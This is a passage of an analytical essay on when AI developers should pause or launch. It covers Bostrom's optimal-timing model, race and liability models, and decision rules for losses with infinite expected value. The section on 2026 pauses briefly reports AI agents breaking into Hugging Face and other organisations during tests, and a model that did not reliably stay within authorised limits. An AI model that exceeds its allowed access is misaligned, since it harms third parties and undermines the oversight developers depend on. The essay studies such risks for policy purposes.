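In Gan's model, customers lose some services during a pause, but people die only if AI causes a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also counts the people who die of illness and old age while they wait for AI that could have saved them. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

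Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, here counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

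The developer can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let $P$ be the current risk from a launch, $k$ the rate at which research reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting a little longer makes a launch safer at a rate of $kP$, but people die at a rate of $m_0$ before they can benefit. These deaths cost long lives only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a chance of $1-P$. His assumptions imply that the best time to launch comes when

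$$kP+m_1=m_0(1-P),\qquad\text{or}\qquad P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0}.$$

The small term $m_1$ on the left accounts for the life that people enjoy while they wait. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the developer should launch once the risk is down to 69%. The threshold falls to 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and to 3.4% if research cuts it by 50% a year.

The table gives some of Bostrom's optimal delays. Figures in brackets show the optimal delay if people value each future year 3% less than the year before, and are included only where this changes the delay by more than a month.

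| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | none | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and if it is very slow, most people would die before it helped. Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With the 3% discount,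 10% progress and an initial risk of 50%, the best delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life after the launch is twice as good.

Gan's and Bostrom's models agree more than their tone suggests, and differ mainly on how quickly research reduces danger, and when. A life expectancy of 40 years means a death rate of about 0.21% a month, which is close to the hazard while development is paused at the start of Gan's scenario. Subtracting these deaths lowers the value of Gan's first month only from 0.117 to 0.115. Even on Bostrom's view, a month's pause with extra safety research would then be worthwhile unless the risk of continuing at full speed were below about 1%.

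### Before or after the dangerous model exists?

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study that system directly. In one version of his model, research cuts the risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25% a year for a year, at 5% a year for the next five years, and at 2% a year after that. Whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best wait in this version is 1.3 years, long enough to get most of the rapid progress. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and pause before using it widely.

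Gan's basic scenario implies nearly the opposite. In Bostrom's model, an AI system that is ready to launch does no harm until someone launches it, except in an extension where the world becomes more dangerous at about that time. In Gan's scenario, the finished system has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month even with safety knowledge built up at full speed, so keeping it for one month of study would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe. A late pause therefore requires containment that works. The break-ins during tests in 2026 are reason to doubt that developers can rely on containment yet, although those accidents were far smaller than the catastrophe in either model.

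Bostrom also lets the developer run tests during the pause and choose when to launch based on the results. Tests always help in his model, but they can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one version, they raise the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, good results justify launching sooner, so tests cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

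He warns that real pauses could go wrong in ways his equations leave out. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Development may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban may become permanent. Most of these dangers are smaller if the leading developer pauses by giving up some of its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

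### Whose future counts?

Readers who replied to Bostrom's article mostly objected to its person-affecting view. One pointed out that people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end, which counting only their own years of life leaves out. Another argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. A third defended the approach, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

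Bostrom answered that he does not hold the person-affecting view as a complete theory, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for elderly parents a shorter one. This is a fair defence of studying the view separately, but the choice of view greatly changes the answer. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys it. If we replace ordinary deaths with this hazard in the launch rule, and progress cuts AI risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 0.9%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay rises from 8 months to 29 years.

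The case for an early launch also weakens if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a world in which death rates fall to the post-launch level as soon as the system is ready. If the initial risk is 50%, this change lengthens the best pause in the version described above from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly, because new treatments need long trials.

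### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mainly to make training and testing safer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported that it would also rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident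 it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. That decision is the closest to the late pause Bostrom recommends. A few weeks are enough to repair a known weakness but leave little time for new research. In Gan's scenario, even if all the compute for capability research went to safety, a two-week pause at the start would lower the risk only from 75% to about 72%.

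## Do competing developers buy safety too late?

Gan's pause model has a single developer, but real developers have rivals, and competition can move the release date away from the one that is best for society. Others bear part of the harm from an unsafe product, so a developer gains less from caution than society does and has a reason to release earlier. Being first may also win customers who then stay, which is another reason to release early. But a developer that waits can learn from a rival's product for free, which is a reason to delay.

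*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) puts all three into one model. Two developers can each release a product now or test it for one period first. An unsafe product causes harm in the period it is released, and the developer then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A developer that tests first therefore gives up a period of sales.

### Waiting only if the rival waits

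Suppose both developers build on the same technology, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A test finds any danger. In each of two periods the whole market is worth 400 if the products are safe, and an unsafe release costs 400 in damages. Developers that release together split the profits and damages equally. A developer that releases first takes the whole market in the first period and keeps 65% of it in the second.

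If both developers wait, each has a 45% chance of earning 200, an expected payoff of 90. The table shows a developer's expected payoff from each choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 63 |
| Release now | 77 | 70 |

Each developer should wait if the other does, and both are then better off than if both release. But a developer that expects its rival to release should release too, because releasing then yields 70 and waiting yields only 63. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". In this example, waiting is better for a developer that thinks there is at least a 35% chance that its rival will wait, so a little trust is enough to avoid the race.

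Trust between the developers no longer helps if the head start is worth more. If the first to release keeps 80% of the market, releasing alone is worth 104, so each developer should release whatever the other does. That remains the best choice for any share above 72%. If the share is below 61%, each should wait whatever the other does.

These thresholds assume that the developers share technology. A head start matters in the second period only if both products are safe, because otherwise at least one developer has left the market. The chance that both are safe is 45% with shared technology, but would be 20% if the risks were independent. With independent risks, the first developer would have to keep 75% of the market before fear of missing out could start a race, and 99% before releasing became the better choice regardless of what the rival did. Developers that build on similar methods are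 therefore more likely to race.

The developers could agree to wait, but Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. An agreement would be enough with a 65% share, because neither developer gains by breaking it, but with an 80% share someone would also have to enforce it.

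### Letting the rival go first

Competition can also delay releases. Suppose the test catches only 85% of dangers and the first developer keeps just 52% of the market.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 59.5 | 86.4 |
| Release now | 53.6 | 70 |

Both developers would now do better by releasing immediately, because real use would reveal a danger that the test might miss. But each prefers to let the other take the risk, so neither releases. If the test catches only 75% of dangers, waiting together is worth just 41.9, and one developer goes first while the other watches. Shared technology also strengthens the incentive to let the other go first, because a developer learns more about its own product from a rival's accident.

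"Too late" here means too late for the developers' own profits. In this example, society is better off if both developers wait once the harm from an unsafe release is about 13% greater than the good a safe product does in one period. Free-riding can therefore protect the public from a release that would have benefited both developers. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm is large enough, society is better off if neither developer releases before testing, unless it gives the second period much more weight than the first.

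### When the loss is bigger than the company

A developer without rivals may still release too early. Suppose a safe product earns the developer 1 per period and gives customers a further benefit of 3, while an unsafe one costs the developer 1 in damages and does total harm of 1,000. A perfect test is available. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, the developer does better by skipping the test if the chance of danger is below 50%, but skipping it is better for society only if that chance is below 0.4%. If the total harm were 10,000, society's threshold would fall to 0.04% and the developer's would stay at 50%.

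The two limits match if the developer has to pay 250 of the 1,000, because it receives a quarter of the benefit and so should bear a quarter of the harm. But that payment equals 250 years of profit, and a court cannot collect it from a company that does not have the money.

The standing case, with the Pareto losses used earlier, shows how this affects the tail. Suppose the loss falls on other people, and the company owes them compensation but has only 1,000 to pay it with. Protection still costs 10 now.

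| Tail index | Cost of waiting, counting every loss | Cost of waiting to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.65 |
| 1.3 | 12.7 | 5.96 |
| 1.1 | 29.4 | 6.07 |
| 1, with losses capped at 1 billion | 40.7 | 6.13 |

The company should wait in every row, even though society should buy safety now in all but the first. Waiting would cost the company only 6.9 even if every strike were certain to bankrupt it. Better evidence that the tail is heavy would change society's best choice but not the company's. Only a company with more than about 1,620 to lose could have a reason to buy early. Compulsory insurance could restore that incentive, up to the limit of the policy.

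### A race with a shared danger

Some catastrophes would also ruin the developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to the scenario from Gan's pause model. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

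Let $V$ be the reduction in total hazard if all $N$ developers slow down enough to finish a month later. They lose only the monthly discount rate $r$, because nobody's odds of winning change, so the delay is worthwhile if $V$ is above $r$. A developer that slows down alone also loses ground in the contest, and makes only one of the $N$ systems safer. It accepts the delay only if

$$V>Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

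where $\kappa$ measures how much an early finish improves the odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of total value. In Gan's scenario $r$ is 0.25%, $\kappa$ is 0.075 and $\pi$ is one half. Together the developers should accept a month's delay that lowers total hazard by 0.0025, but a developer acting alone needs a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

| | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
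|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Same, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If only one developer adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect in a race. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord asks for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

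The scenario shows how a race could arise, but it is weak evidence about how fast developers really race. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three competitors would choose a 50% research share. The 18 months and the 75% risk are therefore assumptions, as they were in his pause model. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for less of the difference. The 69 months would suit the developers' joint profits, which do not include the benefit of earlier progress to customers or the harm of a catastrophe to people outside the industry.

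Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest public support for open models to shrink the first-mover advantage. But published findings also reach foreign rivals, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released.

### An agreement that wears out

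A common rule has to hold even when the parties are tempted to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies two countries that agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower kept going while the leader stopped, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress would come from picking up the leader's advances, but it would have less to pick up as it got closer.

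The leader has those 12 months to discover a secret breakout and respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the response time shrinks, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

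| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | none |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, far longer than any of these. A more equal rival is even harder to restrain. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start, which is more than the agreement is worth in the example. Growth in computing power shortens the response time, so a pause that also froze the number of chips should last longer.

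The figures in months depend on payoffs that Gan assigned to each country and on the assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time shrinks too, the agreement may fail sooner. Even when an agreement can hold, both countries could still race.

### When caution pays

Developers sometimes have good private reasons to buy safety early. In the standing case, waiting costs only 3.1 less than buying protection now. A company should buy now if customers will pay more than 3.1 extra for an already protected product, or if a strike would drive away customers worth more than about 620 in future profits, on top of the loss of 1,000. But these incentives work better for frequent failures than for a rare catastrophe, because customers can reward only what they can see.

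Liability can even make a developer too careful. In the example with harm of 1,000, skipping the test is best for society if the chance of danger is below 0.4%. A developer that had to pay for all of the harm would skip it only below 0.1%, because it would receive only a quarter of the benefit.

A catastrophe that would end every company's profits can also make restraint worthwhile. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster can strike only when the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose that at full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 20% a year. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances half as fast as the companies can, and that the hazard is the same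 however far ahead of it they are.

If the hazard is below 10% a year, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because the gains from racing together outweigh the danger. Above 20%, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so permanent racing by both is not stable when strategies depend only on current positions. Between 10% and 20%, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds.

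Other models predict worse outcomes. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that recklessness can persist even when everyone fears being wiped out far more than they value winning, if the most reckless developer gains a large enough advantage. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see each other's progress and respond, while those in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* decide only once.

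Secrecy weakens that response because a company that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival reacts. At the discount rate of 25% and hazard of 11% a year used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can last only if hidden progress is discovered within about eight months. At a hazard of 15%, the limit is about four years. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could reveal hidden progress sooner, and they would make the most difference when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint.

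## How can one choose when the expected loss is infinite?

Suppose that in the standing case, with Pareto losses and a tail index of 1, protection stops only nine losses in ten. A company that buys now has a 1% chance of a loss, and one that waits has a 1.45% chance. Both have an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs cannot show which choice is better, even though waiting makes a loss 45% more likely.

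We can restore a ranking by comparing the two options before adding up their costs. If we cap the loss and gradually raise the cap, buying now becomes cheaper once the cap passes about 6,700, and its advantage then grows without limit. Chen and Wang propose a comparison that needs no cap. Let $Q_X(u)$ be the cost that plan $X$ stays within with probability $u$. For someone who cares only about average cost, plan $X$ is better than plan $Y$ if

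$$\int_0^1 \big[Q_X(u)-Q_Y(u)\big]\,du<0.$$

We sort each plan's outcomes from best to worst, subtract one list from the other, and add up the differences. The two St Petersburg plans described earlier come out equal because their losses have the same distribution.

Awkwardly, this ranking implies that the company should pay any finite price for a measure that makes a loss less likely by just one in a billion, because a billionth of an infinite expected loss is still infinite. No realistic cap on the loss would justify paying even a million for it. The cap would have to be a number with about 870 billion digits.

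### Telling infinities apart

Some philosophers think the problem lies in the number system. Chen and Rubio, in *Surreal Decisions* (2020), consider three bets on a coin toss. Heads brings infinite utility in all of them, and tails brings nothing in the first, a gain of 10,000 in the second and a loss of 10,000 in the third. The second bet is the best, but ordinary arithmetic gives all three the same infinite expected value. Chen and Rubio use John Conway's surreal numbers, in which adding 5,000 to an infinite number $\omega$ makes it larger, so the bets have different expected values. Their theory covers only a finite number of possible states, so it does not yet apply to a Pareto loss.

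Ord uses a related system, the hyperreal numbers, and sums expected values up to an infinite number $\omega$ instead of taking a limit. A Pareto loss with a minimum of 500 and a tail index of 1 then has a mean of $500\ln(\omega/500)$. With protection that stops nine losses in ten, buying now costs $10+5\ln(\omega/500)$ and waiting costs $1.9+7.25\ln(\omega/500)$, which is larger even though both are infinite.

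The method has unresolved problems, several of which Ord lists himself. He has no principled reason to stop at $\omega$ rather than at some other infinite number. The result also depends on the order of addition. The St Petersburg gamble is worth $\omega$ if we add up its value toss by toss, but only about $\log_2\omega$ if we go through the possible payoffs in order of size.

Neither system settles how much to pay for protection, because even one billionth of $\ln\omega$ exceeds any finite price. Ord accepts that some prospects may be worth infinitely more than others. A company can therefore use his numbers to choose between two imperfect protections, but not to decide when to stop spending.

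### A limit on how much a loss can count

Bounded utility does set a limit on spending. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* recounts an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that utility is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough that people should give up a long and happy life for a gamble between that prize and immediate death. Few people believe such a prize exists. Similarly, if utility had no lower limit, some disaster would be so bad that a company should accept certain ruin to avoid a one in a trillion chance of it.

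Different forms of bound lead to different decisions. If protection always works and every loss above a cap counts as equal to the cap, the company should buy now if the cap is above about 4,700. If the badness of a loss $x$ instead levels off gradually, as $B(1-e^{-x/B})$, the company should buy now if $B$ is above about 8,100. If the company leaves out losses above some level, it should buy now if that level is above about 12,800.

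Ord objects that a bound changes our values even when nothing is infinite. A company with a bound of 4,700 regards a loss of 4.7 million as no worse than a loss of 4,700. It would accept a 99% chance of losing 4.7 million to avoid a certain loss of 4,700. This might make sense for an owner who would go bankrupt after losing 4,700, but not for the people who suffer the rest of the damage.

Defenders of bounded utility can reply that the bound should be far higher. With a cap of a trillion, waiting costs about 58, so the company should spend up to that much on protection now. This budget is reasonable because the mean loss grows slowly with the cap when the tail index is 1. At an index of 0.65, the budget depends largely on the cap, rising from about 12,900 with a cap of a trillion to 144,000 with a cap of a quadrillion.

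### Leaving out the least likely outcomes

Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities instead of capping the size of losses. People ignore remote dangers every day, and doing so as a rule also protects against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomical reward.

Suppose the company leaves out every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing more than $x$ during the wait is $2.5/x$, so this excludes losses above 2,500. Waiting then costs about 5.9, and the company should wait. If it counts each of those losses as 2,500 instead, waiting costs 8.4 and it should still wait. But if it leaves out only outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000, waiting costs 11.7 and it should buy now. The decision depends on the threshold, and nobody has a good argument for either one.

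The rule also depends on how we divide up time. Suppose the wait lasts 20 weeks. The chance of a strike is 1 in 200 over the whole wait but only 1 in 4,000 in any one week. A company that decides each week whether to wait for another will ignore the danger every time, however large the loss. Applying the threshold to the whole wait avoids this, but the company then has to decide which of its other risks to include.

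*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) reaches a similar result without a threshold, using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is no more likely to lose more than any given amount, and less likely for some amounts. Neither choice in the standing case dominates when considered on its own, because waiting may cost nothing or a very large sum. But a company also faces many unrelated gains and losses, and Tarsney shows that enough of this background uncertainty can make the option with the better average dominant.

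For example, if those other gains and losses follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink at a steady rate, buying protection that always works dominates waiting when their average distance from the mean exceeds about 8,100. For a measure that costs 10 and removes only a one in a million chance of a loss, that distance would have to exceed a number with about 8,700 digits. Dominance therefore requires ordinary caution but not extreme sacrifices for tiny probabilities. A drawback is that the result depends on matters unrelated to the danger. If the other gains and losses follow a bell curve, buying now never dominates, however variable they are.

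A company may also be unsure which model of the tail is right, and then an unlikely model can dominate the average. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies the same problem for uncertainty about moral theories. It shows that a theory with very little support can determine the decision under both expected value and a worst-case rule. Averaging after removing the most extreme theories partly prevents this, and taking the median prevents it completely.

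The same methods work for tail indexes. Suppose the company gives a 90% chance to an index of 2, 9% to an index of 1.1 and 1% to an index of 1 with no cap. The average cost of waiting is infinite, but the median is 6.9. If the company removes the top and bottom 5%, the average of the rest is about 8.2, so the company should wait. A weakness of the median is that it would also ignore a 49% chance that the mean is infinite.

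### Minimax regret

The rules so far use probabilities. Minimax regret needs only a list of what could happen. As Dominitz and Manski (2026) write it in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, with $w(c,s)$ for the welfare from action $c$ in state $s$, the rule chooses the action that solves

$$\min_{c}\max_{s}\Big[\max_{d}w(d,s)-w(c,s)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the regret, the difference between the best result possible in that state and the result of the chosen action.

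In the standing case, a company that buys now can regret at most 10, the amount it wastes if the danger is not real. A company that waits will regret 10 if the danger is real but has not struck by the time the news arrives, because it then pays 20 instead of 10. If the danger strikes first, its regret is the loss minus 10. To minimize its largest possible regret, a company should therefore buy now if any possible loss during the wait is above 20, even if that loss has only a one in a trillion chance.

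Minimax regret has an advantage when losses are infinite, because regret excludes losses that nobody could have prevented. If a faulty protection would fail whether the company bought it early or late, the company's maximum regret from buying early is still 10. Minimax regret also weighs overspending against underspending, whereas a worst-case rule considers only each option's worst outcome. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio have applied minimax regret to climate policy, where they saw no basis for choosing among six climate models.

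The obvious objection is that a merely possible loss can decide the whole choice. One reply is to use whatever probabilities we have. Manski studied doctors who know only that the chance of an illness lies within some range. If treatment removes the harm of the illness, minimax regret favours treatment when the midpoint of that range is above the threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile. With a fixed loss of 1,000, the threshold is 14.5% in the standing case. A company that puts the chance of danger between 1% and 20% should therefore wait, and one that puts it between 5% and 40% should buy now. But with an infinite mean loss the threshold is zero, so both should buy now.

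Another reply, from Dominitz and Manski, is to give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list of possibilities, and to multiply the regret in that state by its weight. The weights need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. If an early strike would cause a loss of 1,000, a weight of just over 1% is enough to make the company buy now, and if the loss would be a million, 0.001% is enough. When losses have no upper limit, the weighted regret stays bounded only if the weights fall at least as fast as the losses grow, and the company has no more evidence for the weights than it had for the probabilities.

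### The worst case and the unknown

Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the standing case, buying now costs at most 10, while waiting can cost at least 20, so the company should buy now. This holds even if nothing can go wrong during the wait and the danger is almost certainly not real.

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it can rule out protection that sometimes fails, even though people often associate the rule with caution. If losses cannot exceed a million and protection costs 10, the worst outcome is a loss of a million without protection and a million plus 10 with it. By the same reasoning, maximin rules out buying a lock that a burglar might pick. If losses have no upper limit, neither option has a worst outcome, and maximin gives no answer.

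Dominitz and Manski cite Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue for another form of the precautionary principle, which favours a well-understood option over one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known dangers will underestimate the loss from the second option. Dominitz and Manski represent the surprises by an extra state with its own weight, and put upper and lower limits on how much worse the second option would be in that state.

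With the original fixed loss of 1,000, waiting is better by 3.1 if we count only known possibilities. Suppose that in the unknown state waiting would be worse than buying by between 100 and 10,000. Under this version of expected welfare, the company should buy now if the weight on that state is above 3.1% and wait if it is below 0.031%. Between those weights, the rule doesn't rank the two options. This conclusion assumes that surprises make waiting worse. Protection can bring surprises too, for example if a hurried safeguard creates a new weakness, and the lower end of the 100 to 10,000 range might then be negative.

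### Quantile limits

Banks and insurers often use value at risk, the amount that losses have a given probability of not exceeding. Chen and Wang point out that it is finite even when the mean loss is infinite. Expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond that point, is infinite whenever the mean loss is.

In the standing case, the cost of waiting is 0 at the 90% quantile and 20 at the 99% quantile, while the cost of buying now is 10 at both. A company should therefore wait if it wants to minimise the 90% quantile and buy now if it wants to minimise the 99% quantile. Neither quantile depends on how heavy the tail is, because the chance of a loss during the wait is only 0.5%.

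A ceiling on the chance of a large loss applies the same idea as a constraint. Suppose the company must keep the chance of losing more than 1,000 below 1 in 1,000. Waiting has a 1 in 400 chance of such a loss, so the company must buy now. If the ceiling is 1 in 100, it may wait.

Ceilings are easy to state and to check against a model, but they don't account for how bad the losses above them are. When losses have infinite means, separate limits also can't be added to get a limit on the total. As the pooling example showed, two companies can each stay within a limit and still exceed it together.

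The table shows what each rule recommends in the standing case when protection always works and the tail index is 1.

| Rule | Choice | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, with no bound | Buy now, at any finite price | Whether the danger can strike during the wait |
| Cap on the loss | Buy now if the cap is above about 4,700 | The level and form of the cap |
| Leave out outcomes below 1 in 1,000 | Wait | The threshold; below about 1 in 5,100, buy now |
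| Stochastic dominance | No answer by itself | The size and shape of other risks |
| Minimax regret | Buy now | Whether any loss above 20 is possible during the wait |
| Maximin | Buy now | Whether protection can fail |
| Precaution about unknown states | Buy now if surprises carry enough weight | The weight, and how much worse waiting could be |
| Lowest 90% quantile | Wait | The percentile; at 99%, buy now |
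| Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing over 1,000 | Buy now | The ceiling; at 1 in 100, waiting is allowed |

### Plans that change when the news arrives

The value of waiting depends on what the company will do once it has the news. A rule that recommends one plan today and another tomorrow is therefore a poor guide to whether to wait.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) shows that minimax regret can lead to procrastination. Its example is a student with an exam in two days, but the same reasoning applies to a developer with two months before a release. Suppose safety work costs 10 a month. If the danger is real, the loss is 40 with no work, 25 after one month of work and zero after two.

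| Plan | Total cost if the danger is real | Total cost if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work both months | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Work only in the second month | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| Never work | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The developer should skip the first month and work in the second. But when the second month comes, two months of work is no longer possible. If the developer compares only the two remaining plans, its largest regret is 10 if it works and 5 if it doesn't, so it skips the second month too, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

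Halpern and Leung prove that people who learn nothing new will not reverse their plans if they keep comparing their options with the ones they have given up. If people do learn something, this comparison may not prevent a reversal. In another of their examples, a student plans to study on the second day, then learns whether the exam will be hard. Whether it will be hard or not, she now prefers not to study. Halpern and Leung give conditions on beliefs that prevent such reversals, but note that conditions of this kind often do not hold in practice.

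According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed that any rule that meets a few minimal conditions but does not maximise expected utility leads to some inconsistency over time. A bound on utility is compatible with consistency if it applies to total losses. A company with a cap of 4,700 that has already lost 4,000 should count at most 700 more. If it restarts the count from zero each year, its plans may change even without new information.

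Ignoring small probabilities can be expensive for a company that may later learn more about a danger. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and a real danger has a 5% chance of causing a loss of a million. The overall chance of the loss is 1 in 2,000, so a company that ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 will not pay even 1 for protection today, and plans never to buy it. If it then learns that the danger is real, the chance of the loss rises to 5%, and it will pay 20,000 for the same protection. Since this has a 1% chance of happening, the change of mind costs the company 200 on average.

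A company that foresees this will pay the 1 today to avoid the choice it would otherwise make later. Economists call such a planner "sophisticated". *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) builds a family of rules on this idea. The decision-maker needs probabilities for what the evidence will show, but not for every possible state of the world, and can use a cautious rule after seeing the evidence. In the standing case with no danger during the wait, the company expects bad news 10% of the time and knows that it will then pay 20. Waiting therefore costs 2 on average, so the company should wait, whereas ordinary minimax regret ranks waiting and acting now equally.

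Lim and Park also suggest a test for anyone who prefers a minimax rule. When the problem has a game-theoretic solution, the rule leads to the same choices as starting from the probabilities least favourable for that decision. The test is to update those probabilities on the evidence and ask whether anyone would believe the result. If not, the decision-maker will probably abandon the rule when the evidence arrives, as a drug regulator does when it rejects a drug that met all its published conditions.

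Ranking infinite expectations does not prevent reversals either. In the St Petersburg example, the company will still pay to switch to the plan whose loss it has observed.

A ceiling on risk can conflict with an earlier plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a company must keep its chance of a large loss below 1%. It plans to wait and buy protection only if the danger proves real. The protection works 95% of the time, and no loss can occur during the wait. Today the chance of a loss under this plan is 0.5%, but if the danger proves real, it rises to 5%, which exceeds the ceiling. The company may then have to withdraw its product, which could cost far more than buying protection early. A regulator should therefore state in advance whether a ceiling applies to the whole plan or to each stage. A whole-plan ceiling requires the company to count the risks it has already run, while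 a ceiling on each stage can let many small risks add up to a large one, as happened under a monthly ceiling in Gan's pause model.
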